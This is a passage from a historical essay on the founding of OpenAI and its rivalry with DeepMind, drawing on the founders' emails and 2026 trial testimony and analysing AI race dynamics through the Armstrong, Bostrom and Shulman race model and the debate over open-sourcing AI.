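DeepMind's offer was the lowest from any rival on the list, and lower than OpenAI's own salary after the rise. Brockman did not date the offer, so it may have come before the launch, and DeepMind may have offered other people much more. But ten weeks after Altman had predicted a wave of "massive" counteroffers from DeepMind, Brockman mentioned none. Altman's warning may have been accurate, the rise may have made counteroffers pointless, or Altman may have passed on a rumour that suited his case for higher pay. In any case, the founders acted on what they expected DeepMind to do.

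Google and Facebook made the largest offers, and Apple, which the founders did not fear, was also bidding. The hiring contest of 2012 and 2013 had continued, and OpenAI would have had to compete for staff whatever its founders thought of Google.

The market less easily explains why the recruits accepted lower pay. Altman thought the mission motivated them. He had reason to believe this, but he also had an incentive to tell his main donor so. The Y Combinator stock made the pay cut smaller than it looks, since Brockman valued 0.12% of it at $125,000 a year even after a heavy discount. Someone like Zaremba was probably still giving up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

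### Musk and Hassabis

In the emails they exchanged about the laboratory in 2015, Altman, Musk and Brockman wrote about Google and, in December, about DeepMind, but never mentioned Hassabis by name. Most of the evidence that Musk was already preoccupied with Hassabis comes from the 2026 trial.

Brockman testified that Musk talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "very consistent and fixated". At a dinner on AI with Musk and Altman, the first thing he remembered Musk asking was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" The Verge's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, which reported this testimony, does not date the dinner, but the description fits the one in Menlo Park. Brockman also recalled Musk saying that Hassabis should not be the "Dictator of AGI", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, and told the court he had come to believe the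 same about Musk.

Brockman was a defendant, and it helped his side to portray Musk as obsessed with one competitor rather than as a disappointed philanthropist. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about beating Google, whatever OpenAI's legal form, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). The exact wording of a question asked at a dinner eleven years earlier also deserves some caution.

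The general picture is still convincing, because it matches what Musk wrote at the time. Ten weeks after the launch, he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. In another 2016 email, quoted by The Verge, he called a dinner with Hassabis before the founding "extremely alarming". Mallaby adds that Musk used to call Hassabis an evil genius, on the grounds that he had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. PC Gamer confirms that Hassabis's studio made the game. Musk may have been joking, but the remark suggests how personal his hostility had become.

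Mallaby thinks resentment was part of Musk's motive. In his account, Musk was still bitter in 2015 that DeepMind had rejected his bid, and wanted nobody to build AI if he could not. The second claim cannot be quite right, since by June Musk had agreed to a project to build AI.

Musk gave the court a less personal reason. He testified that Google in 2015 had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance". This was not literally true, since Facebook had a well-funded laboratory, and Microsoft and Baidu had both bid for Hinton's company. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google was by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015. Someone with no grudge against Hassabis could have worried about one company having so much of the talent.

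### What the founders told the public

Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2015) that OpenAI would develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". They promised that it would share any patents, "freely collaborate" with other institutions and encourage its researchers to publish. Musk and Altman were named co-chairs, and the donors included Thiel, who, like Musk, had invested in DeepMind. The founders did not mention Google or DeepMind as competitors, but they wrote of the need for a leading institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", from which readers could infer that existing institutions would not.

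The drafts were a little franker than the published text. On 8 December Musk proposed a line about ensuring that the power of AI "is not overly concentrated". An hour later Altman reworded it to say that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The founders dropped that warning from the text they published three days later, and wrote only that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". They also cut an admission that the pay was "low compared to what others will offer" and wrote that the work was difficult. They may have made that change partly because Altman was arranging a pay rise on the day of the launch.

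The word "safely" later disappeared from OpenAI's own copy of the announcement. It still appears in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), where the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, reprinted the text on the day of the announcement.

Brockman told Musk in November that he did not want "to pull any punches" and would be comfortable with a stronger message. But he also hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning "rather than any particular group or company". He thought this was the best way for it to become a leading research institution. In December, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". Many of the researchers they wanted worked for Google or had friends there, and an attack on Google might have put them off.

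The founders may well have believed what they said about benefiting humanity. This public aim was compatible with their private fear, because they would have seen preventing one company from controlling AGI as a benefit. But they did not say that they were trying to build it before a particular rival. In April 2016, in reply to a question from The New York Times, Musk wrote to an aide that AI's power must not be "controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI.

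They were less candid about openness. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email congratulating him on landing a rocket and asking whether he realised that open-sourcing AI (releasing the code for anyone to use) was no "panacea" for safety. The sender thought it might even increase the danger. His name is redacted in Habryka's collection, but The Verge identified him as Hassabis. The message is friendly and shows none of the anger that Mallaby describes, so Hassabis either hid his feelings or later remembered them as stronger than they were.

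Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." This private exchange took place three weeks after they had publicly promised that the laboratory would publish its work.

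### No foreign rival in the founding documents

The founders never mentioned China or any other country as a competitor in the published emails from 2015 or in the launch announcement. Governments came up only as regulators, whose rules Altman promised to follow and "aggressively support". The founders named Google, DeepMind and Facebook as rivals, and Brockman's list of competing employers two months later added Apple.

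OpenAI's founders had reason to know that China was interested in AI. Baidu had stayed in the auction for Hinton's company until the end, and Sutskever was one of the three people it hoped to recruit by buying the company. Yet three years later, nobody in the founders' correspondence suggested that Baidu might reach AGI first.

Altman wanted a nonprofit to hold the technology for the whole world, and the only competitor he mentioned was Google, an American company. His phrase "Manhattan Project" could suggest a national effort, since the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one first. But OpenAI's donors at launch included Infosys, an Indian company, and one of its advisers was Bengio, who worked in Canada. People trying to secure an American lead would probably have been more careful about involving foreign donors and advisers.

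The reviewer of Mallaby's book, considering DeepMind's side of the story, also thought that Altman and Musk had set off a race for reasons that "seem completely unrelated to China". The published emails are only a selection, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to suppress an early message about China. In 2024 it published one from July 2017, in which Musk forwarded an article about the country's plans for AI. In the same post, OpenAI called it "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI", an aim its founders had not mentioned in their announcement nine years earlier.

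## Why fear of a race can be a reason to join it

A few months before he proposed an AI laboratory to Musk, Altman published two blog posts about the dangers of the technology. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He explained that a machine might kill people without hating them, because they were in the way of some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces the posts, in which Altman recommended regulation. He wanted governments to monitor companies' progress, require safeguards against accidents and fund groups that followed the rules.

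Altman also mentioned the worry that regulation would slow American companies and let another country get there first. He didn't share it, because he thought the American head start was too large for a little regulation to matter. This is better evidence against the geopolitical account than the lack of any mention of foreign competition in the founding emails, because Altman knew the argument before he approached Musk and was not persuaded by it.

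By late May, Altman wanted to build the technology he feared. He still favoured regulation, but he had concluded that nobody could stop the development of AI. He had also written in his blog posts that what happened with the first superhuman system would be very important. Together, these beliefs gave him a reason to care who built that system.

### The counterweight argument

The reasoning that leads from this fear to a new laboratory is the counterweight argument:

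1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever anyone does to prevent it.
2. Nobody should trust the developer most likely to build it first.
3. A second developer of similar strength would keep that developer from holding all the power.
4. People who are able to found a second, better-intentioned developer should therefore do so.

OpenAI's founders never set out the argument in this form, but they stated each part of it. In his first email to Musk, Altman said that AI was coming anyway and that he would prefer someone other than Google to build it. The argument for dispersing power is clearest in an interview that he and Musk gave to the journalist Steven Levy at OpenAI's launch, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes at length. Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few. When Levy asked whether OpenAI might empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most people are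 good, and that many AIs would contain the occasional bad actor better than a single, vastly more powerful AI would. Brockman gave a Wired fact-checker much the same answer in March 2016, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but added that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers".

People at DeepMind reject the claim that they could not be trusted. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who reported to Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about the laboratory "absolute rubbish" in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said its staff were "simply scientists" and had opened their laboratories to the people who later accused them. De Freitas was defending his past work, and a researcher's good intentions would not have constrained Google. But the emails contain little evidence against DeepMind beyond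 the founders' impressions of Hassabis.

The argument also assumes that a new competitor will not make the existing developer less careful. Three researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute gave a reason to doubt this two years before OpenAI existed.

### A model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between teams that can each get ahead by skimping on safety. Altman knew some of this literature, since his posts recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The model has five rules:

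- Each team has a capability, *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds AI first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival.

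A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one is ahead by an amount Δ (delta). The leader chooses a safety level *s*. If the follower accepts defeat, it gets the value of a rival's success multiplied by the chance that the AI is safe, which is (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning at that level is worth almost *s* − Δ to it, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

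(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. They suggest that real teams might reach this point gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other. If both teams start from complete safety, the cuts stop when the leader reaches Δ/*e*, because the follower no longer gains by cutting further. Lower levels can also be stable if the follower has already cut its own precautions by more, so the formula gives the best case.

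The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2. The last two columns extend the model to whether an outsider should join the race, a question the paper doesn't cover.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Value of staying out | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the outsider stays out, the existing developer has no competitor and can be completely safe. The developer's success is then worth 1 − *e* to the outsider, which is 0.5 at an enmity of 0.5. If the outsider joins, with an even chance of leading or trailing by 0.2, then at the same enmity leading is worth 0.4 to it and trailing is worth 0.2 (half of 0.4). Joining is therefore worth 0.3 on average, so the outsider does better to stay out, even though it dislikes the developer.

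With these assumptions, joining makes sense when enmity is below about 0.23 and the race does little or no harm, or when enmity is above about 0.87 and the outsider has almost nothing to lose. At an enmity of 1, joining gives the outsider a one-in-ten chance of building safe AI itself, but raises the chance of a disaster from zero to 80%. Anyone who doesn't care which team wins would much prefer that the outsider didn't join. But a person who expects the race to end badly can still have a reason to enter it if the alternative looks just as bad.

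An even chance of leading overstates OpenAI's position in 2015, when Musk thought its competitors hopelessly outnumbered it. In the model, a newcomer that far behind would have done little harm, because the leader could have kept a large lead and stayed safe. It would also have been useless as a counterweight, which has to nearly match the leader. But the smaller the gap, the less safely the leader can work without falling behind. If the lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

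### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance determines the teams' capabilities. In most cases, a disaster was more likely when there were more teams and, more surprisingly, when teams knew more about capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, while a team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

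When enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2, skill is fairly important compared with precautions. In these conditions, the paper's formulas put the chance of disaster with two teams at zero if neither knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public. With five teams, the chance is 60% if no team knows any capability and about 67% in the other two cases.

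However, extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. Public information can also be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

To reduce the danger, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Hassabis's hope of gathering the best researchers into one project fits that advice much better than the founding of OpenAI. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI and help it instead. Acting on this stop-and-assist clause would have amounted to a merger late in the race.

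### Whose enmity?

In the model, which includes no governments, two private teams that dislike the idea of each other winning are enough to produce a dangerous race, even if both would prefer a safe outcome. This answers one possible doubt about the claim that distrust started the AI race, namely that a few founders' opinions of one another could not have had so large an effect.

But the model can't show which enmity was at work in 2015 or later, because its teams could equally be countries. Only dates, documents and behaviour can show which rivalry mattered. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. They argue that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety, and that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

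Enmity, which measures how a team feels about a rival's *safe* success, also covers only part of what the founders called a threat. It includes Musk's fears that one company would control AGI and that Page did not care whether humans survived. A fear that DeepMind would be careless is different, because it concerns the safety level DeepMind would choose. Someone who expected DeepMind to be careless even without competition would have a separate reason to join the race, if they could be more careful and still win. Altman did not make that argument against Google in 2015.

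Some evidence about how people behave in such races comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about governments and companies developing advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games run between 2020 and 2024. A race between technology companies usually developed, and the players running them often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Players also tended to form national blocs, so corporate and national rivalry operated together. Because the designers built the game around race-like conditions, the results provide little evidence about whether a race was likely in 2015, but they do suggest that people in a race behave roughly as the model predicts.

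### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published *Should AI Be Open?* on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. He thought Musk and Altman were worrying about the wrong danger, because asking who would *use* a superhuman AI assumes that somebody will be able to control it. If Dr. Evil managed that, Alexander wrote, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because that was more control than they had a right to expect.

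Alexander suggested thinking about a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves time. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, with the best researchers choosing to work for Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the results and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon that happens.

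The objection holds only if AI improves so suddenly that nobody has time to react, which researchers call a hard takeoff, and is difficult to control. Alexander conceded on Slate Star Codex that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to manage. He also considered the harms a monopolist might do and found none comparable to extinction. Microsoft had once looked unbeatable but then lost ground to Apple and Google, and governments could break up a company that grew too strong. He would have preferred constitutional government to Google secretly taking over the world, but he did not think such a takeover belonged on the same scale as the destruction of humanity.

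In the terms of the race model, Alexander's enmity towards Google was well below 1, and this was his real disagreement with Musk. If a safe AI under Page's control would be bad but tolerable, starting a second laboratory isn't worth the risk. Musk described that outcome as close to the end of human freedom, and to someone who believes that, almost any risk looks worth taking.

Alexander added that people in the field had given him the impression that competition was "heating up", with several teams moving faster than anyone had expected. He guessed that OpenAI was an "act of desperation" by people who knew the risks and saw no better way to keep up. He named neither the people nor the teams, so this is weak evidence. But it counts against the idea that OpenAI started the race alone, because some people thought one was under way before OpenAI had published any research.

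### Hassabis's email and Sutskever's concession

In January 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk to question open-sourcing AI and included a link to Alexander's essay. He wrote that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous", and that the essay made some of the more obvious points well. He asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) contains the full email.

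Hassabis had an interest in the answer because he ran the leading laboratory, and a competitor that gave away good research would make DeepMind's own work less exclusive. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Sutskever did not treat it as wrong. He replied to his colleagues within an hour of receiving it, with a fair summary of Alexander's case that if takeoff was hard and a safe AI was more difficult to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He proposed that OpenAI become less open over time, and Musk agreed, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported.

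The founders planned to publish less to avoid helping Dr. Amoral, but nobody in the exchange considered whether a second laboratory might make Dr. Good hurry even if it published nothing. That omission matters more to the history of the race than what they did discuss. The published record contains no reply from Musk to Hassabis.

### Bostrom on openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) is the most careful treatment of the debate. Bostrom thanked DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, for comments, so they had a chance to influence the paper, but he took the OpenAI founders' fear of monopoly seriously. He separated the control problem of making an AI do what its designers intend from the political problem of getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

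Bostrom thought openness would probably make the control problem worse in the final stages of AI development. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers will be closer together, and a leader that pauses will lose its place. If making an AI safe took six months of extra work after the rest of the system was finished, a developer with a rival one month behind could not do that work without giving up the lead. It would also risk losing the lead if the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

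On the political problem, he agreed with Musk that openness would make a small group less likely to capture the benefits of AI. But he was unconvinced that many AIs would keep one another in check. He pointed out that competition among humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. Systems built from the same published code might also share the same flaw.

Bostrom considered a compromise very close to the one Sutskever had proposed privately, in which a laboratory publishes its early work and becomes secretive later. This would bring the short-term benefits of openness, including easier recruitment, at little risk. But he noted that a policy a laboratory can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". If OpenAI could stop sharing its work once AI became powerful, its early openness did not protect outsiders from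 OpenAI itself.

He also saw that sharing algorithms would make computing power more important, since a developer could no longer win with a secret idea. This should have troubled anyone whose main fear was Google, because publishing OpenAI's algorithms would not have reduced Google's computing power.

People who worried about AI safety did not all side with Alexander. In March 2016, Hibbard (2016) defended open-source AI in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* and said he wanted overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale projects. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI*, for the Future of Life Institute, that the safety community disagreed about openness and that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrated power. Musk's concern was therefore more than a private grudge, though one could share it and still doubt that a competing laboratory was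 the right response.

A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, shifted the objection from OpenAI's openness to its existence. It argued that a credible close competitor makes DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been on its own. It also argued that DeepMind had at least put some resources into safety research, while OpenAI, by sharing its results, was helping unknown developers who might do less. The argument about competition applies even if OpenAI publishes nothing, and it matches the race model, in which a smaller lead means less safety.

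### The founders' best answer

The founders could answer that staying out would have left a monopoly. Musk made this argument in September 2016, in an interview that Altman published as *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016). He thought control by one company or a few people was very dangerous even if those people were good, because someone worse might steal the technology. He called making AI widely available "the best of the available alternatives" he could think of, and invited anyone with a better idea to suggest it.

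Musk's examples of who might steal AI included a dictator and a foreign intelligence agency. This is an early example of the founders considering hostile states, but Musk used the threat to argue for spreading AI widely, which is nearly the opposite of trying to secure a national lead.

Musk had less to say about Alexander's other worry, that nobody would be able to control the AI. He told Altman that widespread access had to come with a fast connection between people's brains and computers. Then, he argued, there would be no separate AI to fear, "because we are the AI, collectively". No such connection existed in 2016, so the plan's safety depended on someone inventing one in time.

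The monopoly argument is strongest if Google had no serious competition. Other large companies had money and researchers but not DeepMind's commitment to AGI, so a founder in 2015 could reasonably have expected DeepMind to lead alone for years. The claim that the only choices were founding a laboratory or doing nothing is less convincing. Altman's blog posts had recommended regulation and funding for safety research, neither of which required a new competitor, and he and Musk had chosen to delay their letter on regulation.

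The counterweight argument also requires only a second developer strong enough to prevent a monopoly, but the founders wanted more than that. Altman's June 2015 mission statement was to create the first general AI. According to *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017), a Vanity Fair article, Musk believed it was better to try to get super-AI first and then distribute it than to leave it with a technological or governmental elite. OpenAI would have to gain that power before it could share it, and until then the world would have only its founders' promise to do so, which Hassabis had no more reason to trust than Musk had to trust Google's.

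## OpenAI's pursuit of DeepMind, 2016 to 2019

### Hiring against DeepMind

In February 2016, when OpenAI was two months old, Musk thought it had little time. He told its other leaders that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10%, though maybe not above 50%, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The only reason he gave was DeepMind's resources, and he added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". If rival laboratories follow this rule, each will tend to hurry more than the facts require.

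In November 2015, before OpenAI had its name, Musk suggested in an email calling the laboratory "Freemind", to mark it as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The email is among the court exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

Musk now wanted a significant result within six to nine months, so that talented researchers would take notice. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. He wrote that top people produced such ideas, and that large computing clusters helped but "play a less important role". If he was right, OpenAI could compete with Google mainly by hiring well.

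Two days later Brockman asked how far to go in matching other companies' pay, and Musk answered, "Let's go higher." He wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". DeepMind was Musk's reason for paying more, but Facebook and other parts of Google had made the largest offers.

The same month, Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more money than he had budgeted, because of salaries in the field and "the speed at which you want to grow". According to The Verge, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, while Altman would add $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. The pledges totaled about a tenth of the $1 billion OpenAI had announced at its launch.

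### Games as public proof

DeepMind won the attention of researchers and the public in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. OpenAI's main public demonstration also used a game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base.

In the published messages, nobody says OpenAI chose Dota as an answer to AlphaGo, and OpenAI had a good scientific reason to work on games. A program can learn a game by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. Sutskever called this getting "something out of nothing" and thought it was a key path to AGI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella gave a simpler reason in pre-trial testimony quoted by PC Gamer, saying that the objective and the reward in a game are clear.

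Rivalry and the desire for attention had more influence on how OpenAI presented the work. In July 2017 Brockman and Musk agreed to announce their result around The International, Dota's annual championship, and Musk suggested a match against the best player on the winning team. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat top professionals at one-against-one Dota, which OpenAI described in its tax return as "a restricted version" of the game.

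Five months later, when Musk complained that OpenAI was losing to Google, Brockman cited the win in its defence. He counted only two "major demonstrations of working systems" in the previous five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo that also mastered chess) and OpenAI's Dota program. "We benchmark well on this axis," he wrote. His measure was generous to OpenAI. He put the image-recognition network that had started the bidding for Hinton's company in a lesser category, and he dismissed the count of conference papers that had prompted Musk's complaint. Google had submitted 83 to that conference, and the leading universities 20 to 30 each.

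In 2019, Brockman was still comparing OpenAI's results with DeepMind's. Before OpenAI's five-player program played the professional team OG in public, he wrote on his blog that both it and DeepMind's StarCraft program had beaten good professionals in private. If OpenAI won live, he added, "it'll be a first on that front too".

### The compute memo

OpenAI also learned from its Dota project how much computing power it lacked. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that every Dota experiment was using more than 1,000 processor cores, although the program played only the one-against-one version with a very small neural network. For the full game, each experiment would have to be at least ten times larger.

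On 12 July he sent Musk and Brockman a longer argument titled "The business of building AGI". He wrote that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only needed modern hardware, although seventeen months earlier he had ranked computing below ideas.

He argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of slower experiments, and they build bigger models when experiments run faster. The speed of a laboratory's computers therefore limits what its staff can discover. Rich companies had gained little advantage from this until recently, because nobody could use many chips to speed up a single experiment. But Facebook had just trained an image-recognition model on 256 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips laboratories use for neural networks) with almost no loss of efficiency, and Google had used about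 a hundred times the normal amount of compute to automate design work that usually takes up researchers' time.

Sutskever then compared the laboratories' hardware.

| Laboratory | GPUs, July 2017 |
|---|---|
| Google Brain | About 100,000 |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo |
| OpenAI | 600 |
| OpenAI's target | 5,000, as soon as possible |

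The figures for other laboratories were OpenAI's estimates, and Sutskever did not explain how he reached them. Even if his figure for Google Brain was ten times too high, Google Brain still had more than 16 times as many GPUs as OpenAI. He had also heard that DeepMind, the laboratory Musk feared most, ran short of machines whenever Google Brain was busy. OpenAI's hardware gap was therefore mainly with Google Brain, whose leaders OpenAI's founders rarely mentioned.

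OpenAI would have wanted more computers even without a rival, since Sutskever's argument about week-long experiments applies to a laboratory working alone. The rivalry affected how many it wanted. The first item on Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed was to "have the best AI results each year". The target of 5,000 GPUs was only a twentieth of Google Brain's estimated total, but he also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", which was more than the rough equality a counterweight to Google would have needed. He hoped to get that advantage through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras, which he thought could put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition".

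Some of OpenAI's leaders also had a financial interest in that plan. Brockman admitted at trial that he had invested in Cerebras while OpenAI was discussing a merger with it, and that he had never told Musk (Kahn, 2026, *Musk’s court fight against OpenAI produces more heat than light*). Altman was also an investor. The merger did not happen.

Sutskever thought that in as little as four years, laboratories would have enough compute for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four years more. He also predicted that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a neural network, by the end of August, but it did not. His forecasts were too confident, but they made falling behind for even a few years look disastrous.

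### Why a charity looked too small

Musk had begun to doubt that OpenAI should be a nonprofit before Sutskever wrote his memo, and for a different reason. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because its "sense of urgency is not as high". He was worried about how hard people worked and did not mention the price of computers.

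Sutskever's memo added a financial reason. The 5,000 GPUs would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. OpenAI's revenue in 2017, nearly all of it donations, was about $33 million. OpenAI would have spent more than half a year's income to reach a twentieth of Google Brain's capacity. Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year and believed AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware, a sum no donor had offered.

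In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, told Musk that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 had been about $250 million, not counting compute. He guessed that they might now be half a billion dollars a year. The 2016 figure was more than seven times OpenAI's income in 2017. Karpathy pointed out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016, so DeepMind was "fairly cheap" even if it earned nothing. Google could fund DeepMind with little more than 1% of that profit, while OpenAI had to keep persuading donors to give.

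Musk was already disappointed in those donors. According to Brockman's private notes from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash. He said that some of the people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing, and that others would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion.

But OpenAI was not about to run out of money. In the same notes, Brockman estimated it needed at most $150 million for 2018 and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Donations might have covered much of that amount. Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions, though Altman was sure only of tens of millions. Altman also said that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, might give $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but Karnofsky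 had made no firm commitment.

A charity looked too small because OpenAI's founders wanted to reach AGI before Google. It could probably have paid for a good research laboratory, or for one that specialised in safety.

### The talks on a for-profit company

On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's memo, Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk cited China's plans for AI as "maybe another reason to change course". He called the Dota victory in August "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

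The founders then argued for six weeks about who would control the company. On 28 August, Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI and later a member of its board, reported Brockman and Sutskever's position. They insisted that nobody should ever have absolute control of AGI, but they could accept Musk being in charge for two or three years if an "ironclad" agreement then spread the power. Musk answered, "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

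Musk soon resumed the talks and insisted on owning more than half of the new company. Local News Matters reported that Brockman and Sutskever proposed a structure that gave him a bare majority. Musk would hold 51.2%, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold 11% each. Musk had the company registered on 15 September.

Five days later, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure would let him become a dictator, the same danger they all saw in Hassabis. Their evidence came from the negotiation, in which Musk had said he did not want to control AGI but had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They did not fully trust Altman either, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation".

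Musk had a reasonable defence, since he had written a week earlier that his initial control would "change quickly" and that on a board of 16 he would have about a quarter of the influence. But he was asking his colleagues to trust his promise to give up power, when OpenAI's founders had been unwilling to trust Google's good intentions. In 2026, while Musk was suing it, OpenAI said that he had spoken of his children controlling AGI when the talks turned to succession. The 2017 letter does not mention this.

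The counterweight argument works only if people can trust the second developer more than the first. Less than two years after founding OpenAI, its leaders could not agree that any one of them deserved that trust.

Money also influenced Brockman and Sutskever. In a private note that Fortune (2026) dates to September 2017, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In their letter to Musk, he and Sutskever volunteered that the prospect of a financial return had at first kept them from pressing the question of control.

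Musk replied by threatening to stop his donations, but in August he had already approved withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. He kept contributing to the rent for OpenAI's building, but after the talks failed, the laboratory had lost most of its main donor's support and had no company that could attract investors.

### Musk leaves for Tesla

Musk next proposed that OpenAI join Tesla. According to OpenAI, he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion, with more later. The staff did not want to work there. In early November Brockman wrote privately that "the true answer is that we want him out", and he, Altman and Sutskever discussed removing Musk from the board. According to Lopatto (2026), Brockman testified that he and Sutskever decided against removing Musk because it felt wrong personally, even though it felt right for the mission.

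In January 2018, OpenAI also considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of a new digital currency. Its safety researchers worried about the consequences, and Musk, who had at first agreed, according to OpenAI, decided that the sale would destroy the lab's credibility.

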